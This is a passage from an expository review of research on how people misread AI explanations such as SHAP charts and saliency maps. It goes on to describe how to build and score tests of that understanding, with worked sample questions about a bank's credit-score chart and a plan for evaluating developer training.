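Hints can't explain the whole gap, because people with interactive tools opened at least as many hints, reported at least as much effort and still did worse. Other possible explanations include the time people spent, the code they wrote and other differences in the materials, but the experiment can't separate these with about 25 people per group. Kaur and colleagues also worried that people would abandon the version without a tool because it was hard. If some did, those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

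The satisficing account is also hard to refute. People who made little effort with static plots counted as satisficing, and so did people who made a lot of effort with interactive tools, because frustration also leads to shortcuts. A sharper test would pay people for accuracy and see whether they make fewer mistakes. Kaur and colleagues cite a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and others that varied pay and the difficulty of the explanations, and found less over-reliance on the AI. They suspect that practitioners with full-time jobs would need quite large payments.

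Experience with machine learning did not predict who would satisfice. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were a little less likely to choose the wrong answer that stood out on the plot, but background explained only about 9% of the variation. More accurate participants were less confident (a correlation of −0.25) and more likely to suspect errors in the data (0.30). Kaur and colleagues suggest that tools should encourage such doubts. But these correlations pool all five groups, and the group without a tool was more accurate and less confident than the others. The correlations may just reflect that difference.

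### Feeling that one understands

People often lower their opinion of what they know when they have to use it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked lay people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then to explain how these worked. Ratings fell afterwards, an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. It is weaker for facts and procedures, such as capital cities or recipes, because people can easily tell whether they know them. One suspected cause is that people mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. A chart of SHAP values lists a model's features with a number beside each, so it might well encourage that mistake.

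*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using SHAP values. Participants played private lenders who had to learn how a model predicted the risk of default. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing each entry's SHAP value. They could load more requests, or invent one and see its prediction. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 university graduates worked alone online. About two thirds of the 147 said they had no practical knowledge of AI. After each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

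| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | (no such stage) | 4.33 |
| Explored the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote an explanation of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The eight questions asked participants to predict the model's output or to pick the riskiest or safest of three applicants. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so participants had learned only a little.

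Ratings fell most when the online group saw their results. This shows they had expected to do better, but anyone who learns that they got fewer than three of eight questions right ought to lower their rating. The fall after writing an explanation is closer to what Rozenblit and Keil found, but it was significant only in the moderated group, who spent 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 for the online group. Chromik and colleagues infer that explaining a model to themselves shows people the gaps in their understanding only if they put in the effort.

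SHAP values also account for only part of the overconfidence. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and the SHAP values raised that rating by 0.42. They took no test at that point, so we can't tell whether the rise was justified.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks show how they generalised from single predictions to the whole model. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that a feature always pushes predictions in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when they found a case where it didn't. One settled on the rule that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. Such rules often left out another feature that affected the prediction.

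Chromik and colleagues did not test developers, but the illusion probably affects them too, since it affects almost everyone in other domains. Okeson and colleagues' 2021 study provides a little evidence for this. Its extra rankings made developers less sure that they understood a model, although nobody had told them that their earlier answers were wrong.

### Expecting the model to decide as a person would

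People who don't know how a model makes decisions may assume that it makes them as they would. This projection could explain why people reach one wrong conclusion about a model and not another, which overconfidence doesn't explain. Psychologists have found that people also expect strangers' preferences and beliefs to resemble their own.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on 631 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers guessed which of two labels an image classifier had chosen for each of 150 photographs. They knew that the classifier sometimes made mistakes, but not that the researchers had picked 100 photographs it got wrong and 50 it got right.

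Without explanations, workers guessed the classifier's label correctly for 85.3% of the photographs it got right, but only 32.5% of those it got wrong. Someone who always knew the true label and expected the classifier to agree would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The gap was wider for categories that people found familiar. Yang and colleagues see this as further evidence of projection, because people expected the classifier to succeed where they found the task easy.

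The workers may simply have assumed that the classifier was usually right, without comparing it to their own minds. This simpler explanation fits equally well, because they would then have chosen the true label whenever they knew it and guessed when they didn't, producing the same gap and the same effect of familiarity. The risk for a developer is similar either way, since both assumptions lead people to expect too few errors.

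Saliency maps reduced this tendency. When the classifier labelled a barn "flagpole", for example, the map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building, which was a clue to the mistake. Some workers saw both saliency maps and example images chosen by Bayesian Teaching, a method that uses a simulated learner to find examples likely to lead a person to the model's answer. These workers recognised 44.0% of the classifier's errors, up from 32.5%, but did slightly worse when it was right (78.9%, down from 85.3%). Their overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%.

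That gain depends on how often the classifier fails. If it were right on nine photographs out of ten and the workers' success rates stayed the same, their overall accuracy would fall from 80.0% to 75.4%. The explanations mainly made people more willing to expect mistakes. This helps in debugging, where a missed error may do more harm than a false alarm, but it doesn't mean they can tell when the model will fail.

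Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, went on to describe mathematically how people might interpret a saliency map. On their theory, viewers compare the map with the one they would draw themselves to justify each possible label:

P(label | map, image) ∝ P(label | image) × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(label | image) is the probability viewers give a label before they see the map. Similarity is 1 if the map matches the one they would draw for that label and 0 if the two have nothing in common. The number λ controls how quickly the label's probability falls as the mismatch grows.

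Suppose viewers of a photograph think there is a 70% chance that the classifier said "toaster" and a 30% chance that it said "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to the one they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill. If λ is 5, the exponential term is 0.018 for the toaster and 0.368 for the quill. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the quill about 90%. (The figures are invented.)

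To test the theory, the researchers asked some participants to mark the regions they considered important for each label. Other participants guessed the classifier's label with or without a map. Across 89 images, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw maps. Part of that correlation may come from the starting probabilities, which the researchers took from people who saw no map. But the fit got worse when the researchers replaced the similarity measure with a psychologically less plausible one.

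If the theory is right, it helps explain why people read too much into bright regions. Someone who would mark the rails to justify the label "train" will find a map with bright rails convincing, even if the network responds to any long parallel edges.

### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

A saliency map that highlights rails is persuasive partly because it doesn't show what the network found there. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) partly blame gaps like this for misreadings. Folk concepts are the everyday ideas people use to explain behaviour. If a man robs a bank to pay for medical treatment, we might mention his illness (a cause in the world) and his need for money (how he saw his situation). We also think about what would have happened otherwise, for example that he wouldn't have robbed the bank if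 he had been well.

Attribution scores identify the words or pixels that influenced the model, but not how the model used them or which change would have altered the result. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, with an explanation that highlights part of the text. One reader may think the model responded to the country and expect a different result for "Best Indian". Another may think it responded to the type of food and expect a different result for "Best fish". The explanation doesn't show which reader is right, and both may be unaware that they have made an assumption.

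This is a conceptual analysis without a user study, so it can't show how often people fill the gaps wrongly. But technical education evidently doesn't stop people from attributing human-like thinking to an AI based on its explanations. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ehsan and others (2021) in which computer-science students on AI courses did this, as did non-experts.

They recommend that people test their guesses by changing the input and watching the model's response. The What-If Tool lets people do this, but its users did no better in the 2024 experiment. That was hardly a fair test, however, because they averaged less than five minutes for all five questions.

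Xuan and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine lay people about requests for a higher credit-card limit and traced their guesses to leaky explanations, which people can't interpret correctly without knowing details that the explanations hide. The term comes from software engineering, where a leaky abstraction is a simplified interface that works until the user needs to know how it works underneath. A SHAP value measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline. Readers can ignore the baseline when they want to know which feature counted most, but they need to know about it to see why the chart can't show how to raise the score.

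The participants examined three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time. Besides the SHAP chart, they saw a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest set of changes that would produce a different result, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows how the applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. For each explanation, the researchers asked which features mattered most, whether a feature had raised or lowered the score, how the score would respond if that feature increased, and what the applicant could do to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions, but participants mostly answered them anyway.

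| Explanation | Conclusion that it does not support | Who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | How the score would respond to an increase in a feature | 4 of 9 |
| SHAP chart | What to change to reach a score of 50 | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a feature had raised or lowered the score | 4 of 9 |
| ICE plot | Which features mattered most | 9 of 9 |
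| ICE plot | Whether a feature had raised or lowered the score | 6 of 9 |
| ICE plot | How other applicants' scores would respond | 9 of 9 |

The mistakes varied with the display. Participants treated a steep ICE curve as a sign of importance and assumed that any feature in the smallest set of changes must have mattered most. The reasons they gave were sensible guesses about how each explanation worked, which suggests that they weren't just being careless.

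The interview questions may have encouraged guessing. "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that there is an answer, and an interviewee may find it awkward to say there isn't one. The same team later ran an online experiment with 316 people, mostly without technical training, and dealt with this by offering "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer.

The display can't be the only cause. More than half of the participants did not use the SHAP chart to work out how the score would respond to a change, though they saw the same bars as those who did. About half the respondents to the 2020 survey of data scientists misunderstood the score axis, even though they had a tutorial that explained it. Documenting the missing details doesn't ensure that people read them or remember them when they need them.

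### Sticking with a first interpretation

Supplying missing information does not always correct a misreading. In the second part of the interviews, Xuan and colleagues showed participants all three explanations side by side on a dashboard, which together contained the answer to every question. Participants still tended to pick the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. This is another form of anchoring, in which people rely on one chart rather than on one striking feature of a plot, as in the 2024 experiment.

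Confirmation bias made the misreadings worse. One participant ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP bars, and took the match as proof that ICE curves show feature importance, although they don't. Another couldn't understand the increases and decreases on the SHAP chart and used only the ICE plot.

Participants then asked a chatbot questions. It used a language model to identify what they wanted to know and ordinary software to compute a suitable explanation. Its answers contained relevant information but never explained why the original chart couldn't provide it, and many participants kept their earlier interpretation. One read about feature importance and still maintained that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

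The interviews included only nine people and had no comparison group, so we can't use them to estimate how often a dashboard or chatbot would fail. Everyone had also defended their answers aloud before seeing the dashboard, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. People who saw all three explanations from the start might have done better.

Practitioners also show signs of confirmation bias. In the 2024 experiment, people with static plots said that the plots "cross-verified their own understanding". Kumar and colleagues describe a case from Passi and Jackson's (2018) fieldwork with a corporate data-science team. When the developers presented a model, the project managers immediately declared it useful based entirely on its list of important features. A data scientist had to remind them that machine-learning models don't process data the way humans do.

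Some people rely on a tool's popularity instead of working out what it shows, as one SHAP user did in the 2020 study. This fits satisficing, because checking whether a tool is popular takes far less work than checking what it computes. But the evidence is only a few remarks. Nobody in Baghele's study at ING gave this reason, and neither study compared a well-known tool with an obscure one.

### Separating the causes among developers

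These accounts are compatible. A developer may look at a SHAP chart with no stated baseline, assume the bars work like the coefficients of a linear model, feel that this makes sense, and see no reason to check. Every account in this section except projection would then describe part of the same mistake. Projection concerns beliefs about the model more than beliefs about the chart.

The two accounts make different predictions about over-reading. Suppose developers see the SHAP value for someone at the middle level in model A or model B, which have identical explanations but opposite responses, and have to say what would happen if the level rose. If they over-read because they rush, an extra half hour and a bonus for accuracy should lead more of them to answer "cannot tell". If they over-read because they don't know what a SHAP value compares, extra time should help little, because the chart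 doesn't show this. A sentence explaining the baseline should then help even those in a hurry.

The 2024 experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because participants couldn't choose "cannot tell" as an answer. One question came close to separating them. It asked which change to a person's features would flip the prediction. SHAP bars for the current prediction can't show this, but anyone with the notebook could have changed the values and run the model. The overall accuracy figures combine this question with the other four, so we don't know how many people ran the model and how many read an answer off the plot.

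## How to test whether someone understands an explanation

A developer who says that a higher balance would raise an applicant's score may have misread the SHAP chart, read it correctly but inferred more than it shows, or confirmed the claim by running the model. No single question separates these cases. Researchers use seven main kinds of question, and each detects only some errors.

| Kind of question | What it catches | What it misses |
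|---|---|---|
| Read a value off the plot | Reading errors, such as a reversed sign | Whether the person knows what the number means |
| Define the score in words | Wrong or missing ideas about what the score measures | Knowledge that the person can't put into words |
| Choose the correct definition | Common wrong definitions | Lucky guesses, and misconceptions that no option describes |
| Out-of-scope question | Over-reading | Errors about what the chart does show |
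| Forward simulation | False beliefs about the model | Where a correct belief came from |
| Planted fault | Acceptance of a faulty model | Why the person failed to notice |
| Falsified explanation | Acceptance of a wrong chart | Whether the person can interpret a correct one |

The sample questions all use the bank's chart. It starts at the base value of 60 and adds SHAP values of −14 for three late payments, −8 for a balance of $1,200, +5 for an income of $52,000 and −1 for an age of 41, which gives the applicant a score of 42. The bank lends to applicants who score 50 or above. Every multiple-choice question should also offer "I don't know", which earns no points.

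### Reading a value

"What is the SHAP value of income for this applicant?"

| Answer | Points | Why someone might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1 | Correct |
| −5 | 0 | Mixes up the directions or colours of the bars |
| 52,000 | 0 | Reads the applicant's income instead of its SHAP value |
| 42 | 0 | Thinks the bars show the model's prediction |

People can answer this question correctly just by matching a label to a number. In a harder version, the tester hides the bar for age and asks for its value. The four bars must add up to −18 (42 minus 60), and the other three add up to −17, so the answer is −1. Someone who can work this out knows how the bars relate to the prediction.

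Some questions ask for a list, such as which features lowered the score, where the answer is late payments, balance and age. People can list too few features or too many, so the tester needs to measure both precision, the share of listed features that are correct, and recall, the share of correct features that are listed. A developer who names only late payments and balance has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. One who names all four features has a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%.

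### Defining the score in words

"In one or two sentences, what does the −14 beside late payments mean?"

| One point for saying that | Answers that miss it | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of the model's score | "Late payments make people 14% more likely to default" | The value describes the world |
| It is relative to the base value | "Late payments contribute −14 to a score that starts at zero" | The bars build up the score from nothing |
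| It is a share of the gap, averaged over the orders in which features can be added | "Without late payments the score would be 56" | The value is the effect of removing the feature |

A three-point answer might read, "This score is 18 points below the base value, and late payments account for 14 of those points, averaged over every order of adding the features." Open answers can reveal misconceptions the test's author never thought of. But scoring them takes judgement, so two people should score them separately and report how often they agreed.

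*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* followed this procedure. Its 200 participants described the rule that a simulated AI used, and two coders sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and no pattern. The coders agreed on 173 answers, or 86.5%, and settled the other 27 by discussion. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because most of the answers were incorrect. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

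κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published kappa is 0.745, which implies a chance agreement of about 47%. The coders also recorded whether each answer described only the coloured overlay, not the data underneath. They agreed on 97% of these judgements, but only 23 answers did this, so two coders who nearly always said "no" would have agreed most of the time. Kappa for these judgements was 0.841, which is good but less impressive than 97% agreement suggests.

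### Choosing a definition

A multiple-choice version is quicker to score. "Which of these best describes the −14 beside late payments?"

| Answer | Points | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| The share of the gap between this score and the base value that late payments receive, averaged over the orders of adding features | 1 | Correct |
| The change in the score if late payments took a typical value and nothing else changed | 0 | Treats the value as the effect of one change |
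| The part of the 42 points that comes from late payments | 0 | Forgets the base value |
| The gap between the base value and the average score of people with three late payments | 0 | Mistakes a value for one person for a group average |

This question works well only if the model contains interactions. In a linear model with independent features, several of these descriptions can give the same number, and a developer who knows that might reasonably object to the answer key.

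Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, used a similar question about a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and measures how much the prediction changes. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex as the patient. The researchers analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, each of whom saw explanations from each method for two patients.

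After each patient, participants chose among four descriptions of the percentages in the explanation. The correct answer for Occlusion-1 was the change in risk when a feature returns to its baseline value. The correct answer for SHAP was an importance based on different combinations of the other features. The other two options, wrong for both methods, were the feature's portion of the predicted risk and the average risk of patients with that feature value.

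Most participants could read the explanations. Before any exclusions for inattention, 72% of the public sample and 86% of the students named the most important feature for at least three of the four patients. The definitions went much worse. The paper reports its results as odds, which convert to these approximate percentages:

| Group | Chose the SHAP definition | Chose the Occlusion-1 definition | Guessing |
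|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% | 25% |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and the two methods did not differ reliably in either group. The previous page had shown participants a description much like the correct answer, next to the explanation itself. Still, the SHAP option described the percentage as a "representative importance" without saying what that importance measures, so someone who understood SHAP well might have hesitated. Testers can find such problems by trying their questions on a few people who know the method. If those people disagree with the answer key, the question needs rewriting.

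### Asking what the chart cannot show

"If this applicant's balance rose to $5,000 and nothing else changed, what would happen to the score?"

| Answer | Points | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| It would rise by 8 points, to 50 | 0 | Treats the bar as points that the applicant can win back |
| It would rise, but the chart doesn't show by how much | 0 | Takes the sign as advice about which way to move |
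| It would fall | 0 | Reads −8 as a slope |
| Cannot tell from this explanation | 1 | Correct |

The first wrong answer would do the most harm at the bank, because a score of 50 is just enough for a loan. A useful follow-up question is "How would you find out?" The correct answer is to enter $5,000 and run the model.

Someone who answers "cannot tell" is claiming that the chart doesn't show the answer, which is different from admitting "I don't know." If a test offers only one of these options, the tester can't separate people who see the chart's limits from people who don't understand the chart.

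"Cannot tell" also has to be an option on questions that the chart answers, because otherwise its presence gives the answer away. Even then, someone who chooses it every time will get all the out-of-scope questions right. To correct for this, the tester can take the share of out-of-scope questions on which a person chose "cannot tell" and subtract the share of answerable questions on which they chose it. A developer who chose it on three of four out-of-scope questions and one of four answerable ones scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and one who always chose it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

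Xuan and colleagues included "cannot tell" as an answer option in their 2026 online experiment. In an earlier test of 200 people, the same team had used "cannot infer". Participants in the 2026 experiment answered five questions about each of two applicants they had not seen before, in random order. Using new applicants matters because people could otherwise repeat answers they remembered.

Before writing the answer key, the tester has to decide the explanation's scope, and researchers don't always agree on it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed some participants plots of how one person's result would change as each feature varied. Their tutorial explained that a feature whose curve moves further has a stronger impact, and they marked answers about importance by that rule. Xuan and colleagues counted it as over-reading when their interviewees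 judged importance from similar curves. Both keys are defensible, because a tutorial can give readers a rule that the plot alone does not, but the same answer could pass one test and fail the other.

### Predicting the model's output

A single SHAP chart doesn't contain enough information for forward simulation. The tester has to add more examples, such as the charts of a dozen other applicants, including several with low balances and no late payments. The tester could then ask, "Another applicant has no late payments but is otherwise identical. What score will the model give?" Suppose the model's output is 66.

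| Answer | Points | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | Correct: the other charts show that a low balance costs less without late payments |
| 56 | 0 | Adds back the 14 points, as if features never interacted |
| 60 | 0 | Assumes that removing the longest bar makes the applicant average |
| 28 | 0 | Subtracts the 14 points a second time |

People can also answer such questions from what they know about lending. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested SHAP and LIME on 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, using a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. In a trial run, people relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. This makes it harder to answer from prior knowledge, but it also makes the test less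 like a developer's job, where the feature names are visible.

Another precaution is to include cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is right in every test case, anyone who knows the true answers will seem to understand the model. Jalali and colleagues asked about two homes that the model had misclassified. They report that 15 of the 22 people who used SHAP often identified the true price class but failed to predict the model's output.

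*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used a task in which prior knowledge could not help. Participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had labelled A or B, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap showed them where to look, but they were not told which shape to look for. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it.

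The researchers also varied how much of the heatmap covered the right stretch. Each participant saw only one level of correctness.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A tester who uses real SHAP charts should therefore check that the charts are faithful before blaming the reader for a poor score.

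Individual scores also varied widely around the average of 69.0%. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule; nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without knowing why it worked, and others may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. All 11 would have passed a test that only asked for predictions and failed one that only asked for the rule.

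### Faulty models and false charts

The tester can plant a fault in the model and see who notices it. For example, the count of late payments in the bank's data could include payments that borrowers missed on the very loan the model is supposed to assess, which the bank can't know when someone applies. The test-taker gets the SHAP chart and a data description in which the count runs "up to the export date". The tester then asks, "Would you put this model into use? List anything you would check first."

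| Answer | Points | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The count may include payments missed after the loan began | 2 | Found the fault |
| Something about late payments looks suspicious | 1 | Noticed the right feature but not the reason |
| Yes, because late payments ought to predict default | 0 | Accepts a plausible story as evidence |
| Yes, because late payments have the longest bar | 0 | Thinks importance to the model proves that a feature is valid |
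| Only general checks, such as more testing | 0 | Didn't use the chart or the data description |

The tester can also ask the value-reading question, to separate people who misread the chart from people who didn't think about the data. It helps to ask some people the same question about a sound model, because otherwise the tester can't tell someone who noticed a flaw from someone who objects to every model.

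A falsified explanation pairs a sound model with a wrong chart. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues used both planted faults and plots with rearranged feature names. At the bank, the tester could change income's contribution on the chart from +5 to −5, leave the prediction at 42 and ask, "Does this chart correctly account for the score?"

| Answer | Points | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| No, because the bars add up to −28 and the gap is −18 | 1 | Correct |
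| No, because an income of $52,000 should raise the score | 0 | Assumes that the model must agree with common sense |
| No, because the bars should add up to 42 | 0 | Forgets the base value |
| Yes | 0 | Takes the chart on trust |

Anyone who knows how the bars relate to the base value can find this error. If the tester instead swaps the labels of late payments and age, the bars still add up to −18, so nobody can detect the swap from the chart alone. People need access to the model to recompute the values and find the swap.

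### Allowing for guesses

Rago and colleagues' participants would have chosen the right definition a quarter of the time if they had known nothing. A simple correction estimates how many people knew the answer:

share who knew = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the public sample and SHAP, this is (0.32 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 9%. The range of uncertainty includes zero.

The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random. But people with a firm misconception pick the wrong answer that matches it, so the correction underestimates how many people know the right one. How often people chose each option is therefore worth reporting, because guesses tend to spread evenly over the options, whereas a shared misconception concentrates answers on one wrong option.

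Jalali and colleagues discouraged guessing by giving 2 points for a correct answer, 0 for "I do not know" and −1 for a wrong one. With four options, a blind guess earns −0.25 points on average, so answering "I do not know" is better. But someone who can rule out two options gains 0.5 points on average by guessing between the others. Negative marks can also reward willingness to guess, because two people with the same partial knowledge will get different scores if only one of them guesses.

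Asking more questions is often the simplest way to keep lucky guesses from passing as understanding. A guesser has a 25% chance of getting one four-option question right, but less than a 3% chance of getting at least five out of eight right. In the experiment with the wavy lines, a guesser had about a 0.6% chance of predicting 16 or more of the 20 labels correctly, so luck can't explain the 23 people who did that well.

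### Separating graph literacy from SHAP

Some people who fail a test on SHAP charts would have trouble with any chart. Rago and colleagues suggest that future studies should consider graph literacy, the general skill of reading graphs. A tester can measure it with a chart that has the same layout but an everyday subject, such as why a household's spending was $180 below average last month. Someone who misreads both charts probably needs help with graphs, while someone who misreads only the SHAP chart is more likely to have a problem with SHAP.

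Display problems can mislead experienced people too. The SHAP plots in Jalali and colleagues' study had long bars even when all the SHAP values were small, because each plot had its own scale. Eight participants said this had fooled them. Before concluding that developers don't understand SHAP, a tester could give some of them the same values in a table.

Kaufman and colleagues measured how much a display can affect comprehension, using participants who mostly had no expertise in machine learning. One group saw plots of how each feature affects the result. Another group saw the same plots, but could move the mouse over them to see the size and direction of each feature's contribution as a number. The numbers raised comprehension scores by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Scores rose because participants no longer had to work out this information themselves, not because they had become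 better at reading curves.

### Why ratings cannot replace questions

People can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it, so asking them whether it was clear is not enough to test their understanding, even though asking is much easier than writing and scoring a test.

In the first part of Jalali and colleagues' study, participants saw three homes with explanations and then answered four questions about each of two new ones, always in the same order. Partway through, the researchers began asking which home had been harder, and 15 of the 20 people who replied said the first. One explained that by the second home it was clear how to use the charts. But none of these 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly.

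This probably means none of them got all four right, since the average scores for the second home were too high for all 15 to have got everything wrong. The model was also less certain about the second home, which may have made its chart harder to interpret. Among people who used SHAP, scores fell from the first home to the second, even though practice seems to have made the task feel easier.

Larger studies of mostly lay people found a weak link between ratings and test results. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the model's decisions, how easy its output was to understand and whether they would use the chart to explain models to others. These ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with comprehension scores, so they accounted for about 11% of the variation. In Rago and colleagues' study, both groups rated their understanding higher for Occlusion-1 than for SHAP,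 although neither group was reliably better at recognising the definition of Occlusion-1 than that of SHAP. The higher ratings may have come mainly from the format, because some participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as text, while SHAP appeared only as charts.

Ratings of an explanation are a weak test of whether people understand it, even when the ratings agree with one another. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, five ratings of the explanations correlated at 0.65 to 0.83 with each other but at most 0.24 with the accuracy of people's predictions. The correlations with accuracy were somewhat higher, at 0.28 to 0.43, when the heatmaps were fully correct. With the least correct heatmaps, people's predictions were barely better than guesses, but 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

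Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since developers may avoid a tool they find unpleasant. Xuan and colleagues asked for ratings of ease and detail after their test questions and kept those ratings separate from the test score.

### Measuring confidence

Confidence ratings are more useful when people give one for each answer, because a single overall rating can't show which wrong answers they were sure of. Jalali and colleagues asked about confidence only once, after all the questions. People's confidence broadly matched their scores for SHAP but not for LIME, where people with average confidence had a higher median score on the first set of questions than people with high confidence.

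After each question, the tester can ask, "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" The reply should be a percentage. A rating of 6 out of 7 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 75%, but a confidence of 85% can. People should answer before they see any results. The calculation is then

confidence gap = average confidence − percentage correct

A positive gap means overconfidence. Suppose a developer answers four questions that the chart can answer and four that it can't:

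| Type of question | Confidence in each answer | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 90%, 80%, 95%, 75% | 85% | 3 of 4 (75%) | +10 points |
| Out of scope | 85%, 80%, 90%, 65% | 80% | 1 of 4 (25%) | +55 points |
| All | | 82.5% | 4 of 8 (50%) | +32.5 points |

The developer is fairly well calibrated on questions about reading the chart but badly overconfident on questions about what lies outside it. The overall gap of 32.5 points between confidence and accuracy doesn't show this difference, so the gap needs to be calculated separately for each type of question.

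Someone who rates every answer 50% and gets half of them right has no gap between average confidence and accuracy, but their ratings don't help identify which answers to trust. The tester should therefore also compare average confidence in right and wrong answers. If this developer's wrong answers were the ones rated 75%, 85%, 80% and 90%, their average confidence was 82.5% for both right and wrong answers.

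The Brier score combines both aspects. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, subtracts the stated confidence, squares the result and averages over all the questions. Lower scores are better. The developer scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. If a test pays a bonus for a low Brier score, people do best on average by reporting their actual confidence.

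Eight answers are too few to judge one person. At 50% accuracy, chance alone could easily move the gap by 35 points in either direction. A group of 30 people gives a much steadier average, but the tester has to account for how answers from the same person tend to be similar.

### Task performance is a different measure

Employers may care less about whether developers can define a SHAP value than about whether SHAP helps them do their work, which needs a separate test. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 participants to decide which of a model's alerts were false alarms, as a fraud analyst might. Most of the participants were students who knew the basics of machine learning.

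In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000. They saw each case first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. The researchers had decided to treat any difference below 5 percentage points as negligible, and their test confirmed that this difference was negligible. Some students may have stuck with their first answer when they saw a case again. A second experiment with 57 people avoided this problem by showing each person a case only once, and it found no significant effect on accuracy.

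The SHAP values did change how people reasoned. In the second experiment, participants judged whether a pupil would reach a certain grade in mathematics and gave their reasons. For one pupil, the number of absences had a large SHAP value. Absences were mentioned by 2 of the 20 people who judged this pupil without SHAP values and 11 of the 29 who saw them.

Like Oliveira e Silva and colleagues in their experiment with analysts, the researchers didn't test whether participants understood the SHAP values. Even someone who read the chart perfectly could miss a false alarm, because the bars don't show whether the model is right. People could also misread the chart and still do well at the task by relying on the case details or the model's confidence score, the two things students in the first experiment mentioned most often when explaining their decisions.

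## How to measure the effect of training

A developer who gets 60% of out-of-scope questions right after a training session might have done just as well before it. Even a rise in the average score from 30% to 60% doesn't show that the session worked, because people often do better the second time they take a test, and the weakest developers may not come back for the second one. To evaluate its training, a team needs a comparison group and more than one test.

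### A study that a team could run

Suppose the bank's data-science department has written a 90-minute session on reading SHAP charts. It could run this study:

1. Every developer takes a first test with eight answerable and eight out-of-scope questions.
2. A random draw sends half of them to the training and half to a control activity of the same length.
3. Everyone takes a second test straight afterwards.
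4. Six weeks later, everyone takes a third test, which adds questions about a new dataset and a new kind of plot.
5. The control group then gets the training too.

*Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) advises giving the first test before any relevant teaching, and supervising it so that people can't look up or share answers.

The control group is mainly there to measure the effect of practice. Someone who has seen "cannot tell from this explanation" on the first test may work out, without training, that some questions can't be answered from the chart. Both groups get this practice, so the team can remove its effect by subtracting the control group's improvement from the trained group's.

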